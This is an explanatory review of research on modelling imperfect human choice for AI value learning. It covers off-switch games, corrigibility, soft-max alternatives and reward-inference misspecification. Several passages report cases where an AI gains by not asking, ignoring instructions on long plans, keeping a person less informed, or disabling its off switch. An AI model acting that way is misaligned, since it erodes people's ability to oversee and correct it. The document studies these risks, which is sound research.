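Mild noise doesn't have this effect. If Alice only made more random mistakes than the AI expected, she would still choose the better holiday more often than the worse one, so the AI would become confident too quickly, but in the right answer. With circular preferences, the AI's conclusion depends on which options it happened to offer, and it has no reason to go back and try the others, so it would do better to remain uncertain.

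*Value learning for irrational toy models* describes a simple agent that can behave in this way. It consists of three voters, each with consistent preferences, and it does whatever two of them agree on. If they all disagree, it chooses at random. When the voters rank three holidays in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An AI can't learn this agent's utility function because the agent doesn't have one, but designers can still set weaker requirements. For example, the AI shouldn't bring about one outcome when it could have brought about another that all three voters prefer.

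### A rational person who knows less

An AI can also mistake ignorance for a preference, as with the person who walked to a closed café. An AI that knows exactly what a person can and can't see would avoid this error, but it can still have a reason not to ask them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. In its main example, Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to Alice. Not running it is worth 0.

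| Alice's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, Alice has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it would be worth +2, so she agrees. The code runs only in the two cases in the bottom row, so the average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

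Under the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice answers as before. The code runs in every case except the one that crashes the computer, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4.

Alice is perfectly rational here and the AI knows it, yet when the code is legacy she gives the wrong answer on both versions. She refuses the code on 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on 2.0, where it would fail. Neither soft-max nor a model with evenly spread errors would predict this, because her mistakes depend on something the AI knows and she doesn't.

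The AI could also tell her which code it has. She would then make the right choice in all four cases, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. The same is true if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows, as she does in the original off-switch game. If the AI knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to ask.

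### Why a better-informed person may be asked less

Between these extremes, an AI does not always defer more to a person who knows more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B.

| Alice's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first Alice can see only the first digit of the version, so she can't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. The best policy is for the AI to ask about both types of code and for Alice to agree only when the version is 2.0. This policy is worth (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

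Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the AI still always asks, she will agree on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. But the AI can do better by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She then refuses on 1.0 and agrees otherwise, so the code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the average is 8/6. Before, this policy would have averaged only 5/6, because she couldn't tell the harmful case on 1.0 from the good one on 1.1. Her new knowledge makes her answers about code B much more useful, but her answers about code A are still poor.

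Asking can also act as a signal. If Alice knows the AI's policy, she can infer from being asked that it has code B. Garber and colleagues checked whether the effect depends on such signals by considering a person who doesn't draw conclusions from being asked. Giving her more information could still make the AI defer less. It could even make her worse off, which never happens when both sides coordinate perfectly. In such cases, an AI might gain by keeping her less informed.

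Improving communication can have similarly odd effects if it is still incomplete. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the AI one more message to send makes it switch from always asking to almost never asking. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

Alice's payoff goes up when the AI doesn't ask in these games, but that doesn't necessarily mean the AI is helping her. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not contain everything she wants. An AI that disables its switch to raise that payoff could then harm her, much as Milli's robot did when it lacked a feature.

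### Long plans, and errors nobody expected

Real assistants also have to propose plans with many steps. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) argues that people will make more mistakes when judging a long, complicated plan than a single action, so an AI that knows this will be more likely to ignore their instructions.

The probit formula from the off-switch game can illustrate this. Suppose the AI's belief about the value of a whole plan has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and Alice misjudges each step independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Her noise for a plan of n steps then has a standard deviation of √n. The AI gains by asking her about plans of up to 11 steps, but it does better to go ahead without asking if the plan has 12 or more.

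Freedman and Gleave suggest that people approve a plan only if the AI will ask again before every small step. But a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless. A commenter on their post also doubted that people can judge small steps safely, since nobody could tell what an AI was doing by individually approving the bits it sent over the internet.

Multiple rounds create another problem, even with a rational human. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and the AI proposes an action worth −1. The human tells it to shut down. An alternative worth +1 might exist, so the AI does better to stay on, do nothing for that round and propose something else next. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". If she still chooses "shut down", the AI can infer that no other action it could take would be worthwhile.

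The same commenter thought that they had put too much weight on irrationality. On this view, an AI can cope with an irrational human as long as it knows exactly how she is irrational and its initial belief doesn't rule out her real values, and the serious trouble comes when its model of her is wrong. Milli and colleagues' theorem supports the first point, since it shows that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one. But the theorem is about Alice's utility and doesn't guarantee that she keeps control. The better an AI knows her faults, the more often it may be right to overrule her, and when it does, she can't easily tell whether it has understood or misunderstood her.

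In Gleave's example of the second possibility, an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it may decide that you are biased against admitting how plain your tastes are. One of the two authors agreed that wrong models of humans are a severe problem and thought that eliminating them would require simulating human minds. That author therefore preferred methods that tolerate a wrong model, perhaps by staying uncertain between several.

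### Putting deference first

Another approach builds deference into the AI's utility function instead of deriving it from the AI's uncertainty about the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives this function five parts, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights differ so much that the task can never outweigh the parts above it. This is called a lexicographic ranking, after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter before the second.

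The first part gives the AI +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Suppose the five weights are 500, 400, 300, 200 and 1, and the task is worth between −90 and 90. If the AI acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 500 = 1,000. It could gain at most 980 (600 from the part about truth, 200 from the part about irreversible effects and 180 from the task), so it waits.

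This calculation doesn't include the probability that Alice will answer correctly, so the AI waits for her however often she errs and whatever each of them knows. In the file-deletion game, it would always ask her. Since it also wants to do the task well, it could truthfully tell her which code it had, which would raise her payoff to 2. But in the self-driving car, it would also give the toddler the off switch and lose nearly half the value of the trip.

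Nayebi accepts that an AI can defer reliably and still do more harm than good. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant, meaning that she always refuses an action when her information suggests it is worse than shutting down. A soft-max chooser doesn't meet this condition. With τ = 3, for example, Alice approved about a fifth of the bad hotels. So although the AI's willingness to be shut down no longer depends on a model of the human, the guarantee that she benefits from it still does.

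The approach also assumes that the five parts are accurate. If the AI has to learn them, Nayebi's proven upper limit on the chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors in its learning and planning. Nayebi sees learning them well as the main remaining challenge. A sign error in the part that rewards waiting would be as dangerous as the one in Carey's game, but that part is a short rule about the AI's own moves, which should be easier to check than a description of everything a person wants.

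## Which other models of imperfect choice describe people better?

Most alternatives to soft-max keep its exponential function. Some change the value that the person acts on, which may leave out distant consequences, rest on a false belief or exaggerate losses. Others change the random errors, so that the same mistake recurs or people err more in some situations than in others. The threshold model from the off-switch games is unusual in dropping the exponential.

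### Looking only a few steps ahead

A person with a planning horizon of h steps ignores everything that happens later:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × the most reward obtainable in the next h steps, starting with that action)

A model with a limited planning horizon captures how people miss consequences just beyond the point where they stop looking ahead. Suppose a chess player who looks three moves ahead takes a pawn, worth 1, and loses a queen, worth 9, on the fourth move. An observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the player is deliberately letting a child win. If the observer assumes soft-max with β = 1 and full foresight, a player who wanted to win would take the pawn only about once in 3,000 times, so the observer becomes 97% confident that the player wants to lose. If the observer instead knows about the three-move horizon, taking the pawn looks like an attempt to win, and the probability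 that the player wants to lose falls from 1% to 0.4%.

*Human irrationality* (2021) builds a range of imperfect planners by altering one step of a standard planning algorithm. This step, the Bellman update, calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. A rational planner picks the best action at each update, while a soft-max planner picks with some randomness. Other planners distort the rewards or misjudge the odds, in the extreme case treating every possible next situation as equally likely. A single number sets the severity of each fault.

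### Temptation

Hyperbolic discounting describes people who plan to resist a temptation and then give in. A reward U that arrives after a delay d counts as

U ÷ (1 + k × d)

where k sets how steeply its value falls. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone with k = 1 per day who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will change their mind when the 30th day comes. Someone who discounted by a constant percentage per day would never reverse in this way.

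Such a person's choice also depends on whether they foresee the reversal. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10, with k = 1 per minute. The doughnut shop is three minutes away, and the café is one minute beyond it. At the start, the café counts as 10/5 = 2 and the doughnut as 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café as only 5. A naive person doesn't expect this and eats a doughnut. A sophisticated person plans for it at the start by choosing a detour that avoids the shop and adds a minute. The café then counts as 10/6, or about 1.67, which still beats the 1.5 for the doughnut they would otherwise eat.

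Evans and colleagues combine these two types with soft-max noise and infer a person's utilities, discount rate and type together. In one test, a simulated person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a longer route to reach the café. An observer who assumes soft-max without hyperbolic discounting concludes that the person prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program instead gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation.

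They then asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% said the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers it should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. Their other experiments support the model better. When 120 people who knew that the walker had chosen the café before rated explanations of the walks, they gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These experiments show how people interpret each other's behaviour, and those interpretations may not match what the person being watched really wants.

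Real people may fall between naive and sophisticated. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites several lines of evidence that most people expect some temptation but underestimate it. Describing them requires two numbers, the actual strength of the temptation and the strength they expect.

### False beliefs

For people who are wrong about the world, like the person who walked to a closed café, Evans and colleagues calculate expected utility from the person's own beliefs:

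P(action) ∝ exp(β × the sum, over possible states of the world, of the person's probability for the state × the action's utility in it)

Suppose someone walks past a closed noodle shop and then eats at a vegetarian café. An observer who assumes the person knew the shop was closed learns nothing about how much they like noodles. If the person probably thought it was open, the same walk is good evidence that they like noodles more than anything at the café. But they might also have taken this route to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop. When Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain such walks without telling them what the walker knew or liked, the participants cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

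### Gains, losses and small probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes choices between gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and give losses extra weight. They also treat small probabilities as larger than they are. A simple version is

value of a gamble = the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its outcomes

v(x) = x for a gain and λ × x for a loss

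w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where x is the size of an outcome and p its probability. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, this is just the expected value. With λ = 2 and γ = 0.65, losses count double, a 1% chance counts as 6.7%, a 10% chance as 18%, and a 90% chance as 79%.

Suppose Maria accepts each of the bets below exactly half the time. Under soft-max, this means accepting and refusing are worth the same to her, so an observer can work out how much she values the bicycle or the phone.

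| Bet | Value inferred from soft-max over expected value | Value inferred from soft-max over prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning a bicycle or losing $100 | Bicycle: $100 | Bicycle: $200 |
| 10% chance of winning the bicycle, otherwise losing $22.50 | Bicycle: $203 | Bicycle: $199 |
| Paying $20 to insure a phone against a 1% chance of losing it | Phone: $2,000 | Phone: $297 |

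Maria accepts the first bet only if the bicycle is worth at least twice what she might lose. In the second, her aversion to losses and her exaggeration of the small chance of winning almost cancel, so the simpler observer gets the right answer by luck. The insurance involves only losses, so loss aversion makes no difference, but she treats the 1% risk as if it were almost 7%. The simpler observer's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it will infer two different values for the same bicycle.

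However, loss aversion isn't clearly a mistake. *Human irrationality* models it by transforming each reward before planning, and points out that this is equivalent to rational planning with the transformed rewards. If losing $100 really hurts Maria twice as much as winning $100 pleases her, the AI should respect that. Her choices would look the same if she were overweighting losses by mistake, so a designer has to decide whether to treat λ as part of her utility or as an error.

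### Mistakes that recur

Soft-max treats each mistake as a fresh accident. If an observer already knows what a person wants, none of the person's past mistakes help to predict the next one. But people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, therefore apply the exponential to whole policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act in every situation:

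P(policy) ∝ starting weight × exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws one policy at random and sticks to it, so their mistakes recur. The starting weights can favour policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. Suppose a soft-max model gives A a 12% chance each day. After the four days, it still gives A a 12% chance on the fifth. The policy model's prediction for A rises from 20% to 93%, using the starting weights from Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments and the average daily reward in the exponent.

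The two models also lead an observer to infer different values. Suppose the observer initially considers each route equally likely to be better for the walker. After four days of route A, an observer who uses soft-max is 99.97% confident that A is better, because each day counts as separate evidence. An observer who uses the policy model is 86% confident, and more days of route A would never raise this above 88%, because the model treats a habit as a single choice.

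Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchen layouts, they used the policy model and soft-max to predict each player's next action from the actions so far in a game of about three minutes. Soft-max did no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate a separate set of human games, even though its only human data came from the game in progress.

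Soft-max failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay" (doing nothing), and a model can score well by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, soft-max improved but still did worse than the other two. On the remaining actions, the policy model was slightly less accurate than the imitation network.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners to cooperate with each model of a human, then paired the partners with a simulated player that imitated people. Over 1,000 games from each starting position, the partners trained on the policy model did consistently better than those trained on soft-max. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether a partner could remember the player's earlier actions. The experiment had no live human players, and it did not test whether the policy model improves inferences about rewards, which they left to later work.

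### Options that resemble each other

The problem of the red and blue buses also arises in robotics, where many of the paths open to an arm are nearly identical. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) ÷ (total similarity between the path and all the available paths)

The model calculates how similar paths are from their features, such as distance from an obstacle. Similarity falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. If three paths are practically identical, each gets a third of the weight it would otherwise have.

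One experiment compared soft-max with LESS by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle. In a control group with one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Soft-max predicted that 23% would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the soft-max prediction but not from the LESS one. The sample was small, and neither model predicted people's slight preference for one of the three right-hand routes.

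A soft-max observer with β = 1 would infer from the 41% that the left route was better than each right-hand route by 0.73. But the control group had preferred the right by 0.10. A LESS observer would also infer a preference for the right, but of 0.36.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An observer can't list every possible path, so the inferences depended on which paths the researchers sampled. In two of the three tasks, LESS generally gave more consistent results than soft-max when learning from one person. Soft-max was more consistent when they pooled the data from all 12 people. They couldn't tell which was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' real reward functions.

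### Error rates that vary

People make more mistakes in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the situation:

P(path) ∝ exp(the sum of β(s) × reward(s) over the situations s along the path)

Suppose a cook picks the better pan 95% of the time but the better dishcloth only 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the same β for both choices concludes that the choice of pan matters three times as much to the cook. But if the cook is more careful about pans, with β = 3 for pans and β = 1 for dishcloths, the two choices matter equally.

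As with a constant β, one person's behaviour reveals only the product of β(s) and the reward. Lerner hopes to separate the two by observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. This helps only if different people find different situations difficult. If everyone takes more care with pans, the observer still can't tell whether pans matter more to them or they just choose more carefully when handling pans. Lerner recovered the right values in a simple simulation but didn't run the planned tests on human data.

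Horter and colleagues let β vary between the comparisons that train a language model. Another language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they set

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β drops around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The formula reduces the influence of suspicious choices but can't reverse them, so it doesn't use the direction of a bias to work out what the person really prefers. It did make the trained models favour unbiased answers more often, though Horter and colleagues generated the biased choices artificially.

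Allowing for a constant rate of careless errors can greatly change what an observer infers from someone's choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Paul Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people follow soft-max 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. This assumption suits someone who occasionally presses the wrong button. In the earlier example, Maria takes coffee once, which counts against the hypothesis that she prefers tea by 10 units. With this error rate, the observer needs to see her take only 4 cups of tea, instead of 14, to favour that hypothesis again.

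### People who are still learning what they like

A person may choose badly because they don't yet know what they enjoy. Suppose someone watches 12 comedies, then tries a thriller and watches 8 thrillers in a row. An observer who uses a soft-max model with fixed preferences and β = 1 would infer that they like comedies more than thrillers, by ln(12/8), or about 0.41. But the person has more likely discovered that they prefer thrillers.

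*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. It first assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner. Their regret after T choices is the total reward they would have got by always picking the best option, minus what they got. They are a no-regret learner if this regret has an upper limit f(T) for which f(T)/T shrinks towards zero, which means their average loss per choice vanishes over time.

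The main guarantee comes from a simple rule, which assumes that the person's last choice is best for them. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this rule loses at most 1 + f(T) in total compared with always picking the best option. The f(T) covers the person's mistakes, which the observer repeats one step later, and the 1 covers the observer's first guess. If f(T) is √T, the loss over 10,000 choices is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

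The same assumption is too weak to reveal how much the person likes the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they hate comedies or like them just as much. No method can tell these cases apart, so the error in the inferred rewards can stay large forever.

An observer can do better if the learner is noisy. Suppose the learner chooses by soft-max from their current reward estimates, and these estimates converge to the truth. The observer can then infer the rewards from the logarithms of how often the learner has chosen each option, and the average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T if the learner learns at a similar rate. The observer must know β, and the guarantee is weak when the learner hardly ever picks some of the options.

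### Tests on large datasets

Hong, Fan and Wang (*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, 2026) compared several value formulas on choices13k, a dataset with about 50 human choices for each of 8,931 pairs of gambles. They used a program to search for formulas that fit well and put each one into a soft-max rule. The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option.

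| Value in the soft-max rule | Fitted constants | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting the preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same prediction every time) | 1 | 22 points | 50% |
| Expected money | 2 | 16 points | 77% |
| Expected utility | 4 | 15 points | 81% |
| Prospect theory | 8 | 14 points | 82% |
| Prospect theory with separate weights for each option's advantage | 10 | 14 points | 81% |

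Soft-max over expected money achieves most of the improvement, and prospect theory reduces the remaining error by about two points. Chance variation among 50 people would produce an error of up to 7 points, but the errors of all these formulas are larger than that, so they still leave out something systematic about how people choose.

These models may also miss how people see the problem. Hong and colleagues also asked about 2,600 people to decide which of two customers to target with a promotion. Some saw only each customer's chance of buying, while others also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one or two sales. The extra probabilities added no new information, but they substantially changed people's choices. Prospect theory helped explain the choices of those who saw them, whereas a simpler rule based on the customers' chances of buying described the others' choices well. A model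 that depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities can't fit both groups.

People may also choose imperfectly because some options are hard to compare. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that people choose less consistently when the options involve pronounced trade-offs, and that this explains a large share of the inconsistency in their experiments. Their model also produces patterns that look like probability weighting and hyperbolic discounting. When they changed the trade-offs, some classic biases reversed. If they are right, an observer who fits a discount rate to someone's choices may instead be measuring how hard the comparisons were.

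But when people disagree, their combined choices can look as if the options were hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes an experiment in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. Given the first two figures, soft-max implies that the third should be 88%. The difference may be because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the figures also fit a population of perfectly consistent people, 61% of whom prefer KitKat to fruit snacks. In this dataset and another on judging images, Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the departures from soft-max and similar rules.

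The largest test used a language model instead of a simple formula. *Centaur* (2024) describes the model, which was trained on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the model provides no mechanism of thought and could in principle fit any behaviour, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that the model's success on a standard learning task reflects a resemblance to human output rather than to human thinking. As with Dana, even perfect predictions wouldn't show which choices were mistakes.

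### What each extra parameter costs

The more faults a model allows for, the more ways there are to explain the same behaviour. If someone takes a detour around a doughnut shop, the observer has to consider whether they wanted noodles, feared temptation or chose partly at random. If an observer considers ten possible values for each unknown, a model with one utility and β has 100 combinations to compare. Adding a discount rate, a loss-aversion factor and a probability weight raises this to 100,000, and many of them will fit a short record of choices equally well. Leaving a parameter out also causes problems, because the observer then attributes its effects to the person's values.

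One remedy is to measure the parameters separately, in tasks where the observer already knows what the person is trying to achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even estimating β requires a known reward function. But parameters measured in one task may not hold in another. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, changing the display changed which formula fitted best.

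## How far do inferred values go wrong when the model of mistakes is wrong?

Every formula in the previous section leaves something out, so an AI that infers values from behaviour will always use a model of human choice that is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives mostly accurate values, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the values. Theorems, simulations and small experiments, most of them from 2020 to 2024, suggest that both can happen, depending on the kind of error and on how much the AI already knows about the person's values.

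### Simulated people with known values

Nobody can observe a real person's values directly, so in *Human irrationality* Chan, Critch and Dragan tested inferences on simulated people whose reward functions they had chosen. They gave each simulated person a fault, such as short-sightedness or over-optimism, and varied how severe it was. An observer then used Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's reward function from their actions.

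The observer's score was its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that learns nothing about 25 equally likely candidates scores ln 25, or about 3.2.

One of their settings was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect, each worth between 0 and 4. In their example, a short-sighted person heads for the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is more than four steps away. A soft-max chooser with full foresight would take this path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one.

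Suppose the top reward is really worth 4 and the bottom one 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore the holes and treat the walk as a single choice between the two rewards. If each can be any whole number from 0 to 4, there are 25 possible pairs. An observer who knows about the four-step limit learns only that the bottom reward is worth more than 0, which leaves 20 pairs. An observer who assumes soft-max concludes that the bottom reward is probably at least as good as the top one, and gives the true pair almost no probability.

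| Person | Observer's model | Probability given to the true pair | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, walks to the top | Soft-max, β = 10 (nearly correct) | 8% | 2.5 |
| Short-sighted, walks to the bottom | Short-sighted (correct) | 5% | 3.0 |
| Short-sighted, walks to the bottom | None (ignores the walk) | 4% | 3.2 |
| Short-sighted, walks to the bottom | Soft-max, β = 1 | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| Short-sighted, walks to the bottom | Soft-max, β = 10 | less than 1 in 100 trillion | 32.5 |

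A well-informed observer loses 0.5 because of the person's short-sightedness, and an observer with the wrong model loses up to 29.5 more. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in small random decision problems and in a driving simulator. Assuming soft-max with β = 10 did far more damage than the person's faults did, and an observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour.

A roughly correct model often avoided most of this damage. An observer who knew the type of fault but not its severity usually did better than one who assumed soft-max. The same was true of an observer who thought a short-sighted person discounted the future steeply, when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon.

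Some faults made a person's values easier to infer if the observer knew about them. In the driving simulator, the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.38, about what it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally in most cases but went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. This lowered the log loss to 0.69, equivalent to giving the true reward function a 50% chance.

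In the random decision problems, every fault except loss aversion improved inference at its most revealing level of severity, but many other levels made inference worse. The observer also knew the fault exactly, which is rarely possible with real people.

### Which errors can a model absorb?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong models of human choice still lead to the right reward function. They imagine an observer with unlimited data, who knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The observer picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour if its human model were correct. They call the model robust to a certain kind of person if the reward function picked is always equivalent to that person's true one.

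Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker sense, meaning they have the same best policies, or in a stronger sense, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

The assumption that people choose perfectly isn't robust to any error, even in the weaker sense. An observer who makes it infers that the actions a person uses in each situation are exactly the best ones. The assumption is wrong only if the person sometimes uses a different set of actions, and then the observer gets the best policies wrong.

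Soft-max tolerates much more error in the model of mistakes. A soft-max observer treats the most frequent action in each situation as the best one, so it finds the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. The exact frequencies of the person's mistakes don't otherwise matter.

The stronger guarantee, that the observer ranks all policies correctly, is much harder to get. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes soft-max has this guarantee only if the person does follow soft-max and the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

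| How the person really chooses | Does a soft-max observer always find the best policies? | Does it always rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-max with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Probit noise | Yes | No |
| Even errors | Yes | No |
| Soft-max, but more careful in some situations | Yes | No |
| Short-sighted, like Dana | No | No |

For example, suppose tea is worth 10 to Maria, coffee 9 and water 0. She picks tea 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, because her mistakes are equally likely to be coffee or water. An AI that assumes soft-max choice with β = 1 correctly infers that tea is best, but it also infers that coffee is no better than water and that tea beats both by ln 18, or about 2.9. Suppose the AI then has to choose between making coffee and using a faulty machine that produces tea half the time and water otherwise. The machine is worth 5 to Maria on average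 and coffee is worth 9, but the AI will use the machine because it infers that the machine is better than coffee by about 1.4.

Both guarantees apply only to the environment in which the observer watched the person. If the effects of actions or the discounting of later rewards change, none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies, even if the model of the person is perfect.

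### Small errors with large effects

This first analysis treated an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it couldn't distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if the orders are opposite. At a distance of about 0.5, the two orders are almost unrelated. The distance also gives an upper bound on how much a person can lose, relative to the range of possible results, when an AI pursues the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

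They found three kinds of error that can be arbitrarily small and still allow a distance of 0.5 or more.

The first error is in the discount factor γ, the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. Suppose a course costs Dana 8 this year and brings her 10 next year. She uses γ = 0.90, so the course is worth −8 + 0.90 × 10 = 1 to her. The AI learns from her choices that the course is worth 1, but it assumes γ = 0.91 when it infers the cost and benefit. A cost of 8.1 and a benefit of 10 would fit, but so would a cost of 181 and a benefit of 200, because −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1. With the correct γ, the second pair gives −181 + 0.90 × 200 = −1, so the course looks like a bad idea.

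An AI that keeps using 0.91 would still recommend the course, because its two errors cancel. Harm comes if it later switches to the right discount factor, or passes the reward function to a system that uses the right one. A smaller initial error can cause the same reversal. For example, it would have happened if the AI had assumed 0.901 and the course had a cost of 1,801 and a benefit of 2,000.

An error about what actions lead to can have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the grid weren't slippery, the person would always move straight right, and would get 1 under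 the first function but −1 under the second.

The third kind is a small error in the observed behaviour, for instance because the AI has seen only a limited sample. If tea is worth 100.02 to Maria and coffee 100, soft-max with β = 1 implies that she picks tea 50.5% of the time. If the values are swapped, she picks it 49.5% of the time. A shift of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, which counts as the maximum distance of 1, even though Maria would lose only 0.02 by getting the wrong drink. The scale measures losses relative to the largest possible loss, so a reversed preference counts as equally serious whether it is weak or strong.

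A wrong β isn't on this list, because with unlimited data it only rescales the inferred rewards, as with Milli and colleagues' robot.

These worst-case theorems prove that an observer could infer a badly wrong reward function, not that it usually will. In the course example, the AI would go badly wrong only if it inferred a cost of 181 rather than 8.1. If it knew that no benefit was larger than 20, the wrong γ could shift its estimate of the course's value by at most 0.2, and it would still recommend the course. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer then has to be sure that the true reward function satisfies them.

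### When better models give better values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion, although it too began with a worst case. It measured the error in a human model by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's choice and the probability the model gave it. A perfect model scores 0. If a person picks the better of two options 95% of the time and the model gives each option a 50% chance, the model scores about 0.5.

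In their worst case, a person can choose any number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether the person likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). Suppose the person likes low numbers and follows soft-max, except that they irrationally favor one tiny interval close to 1, where every number is a billion times as likely as soft-max implies. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so soft-max remains an accurate model overall. But an observer who assumes soft-max and sees one choice from this interval will infer that the person likes high numbers.

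Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that when actions are continuous, a case like this exists for any set of observed choices and any model error, however small. They consider it unlikely in practice because the person's bias has to occur at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

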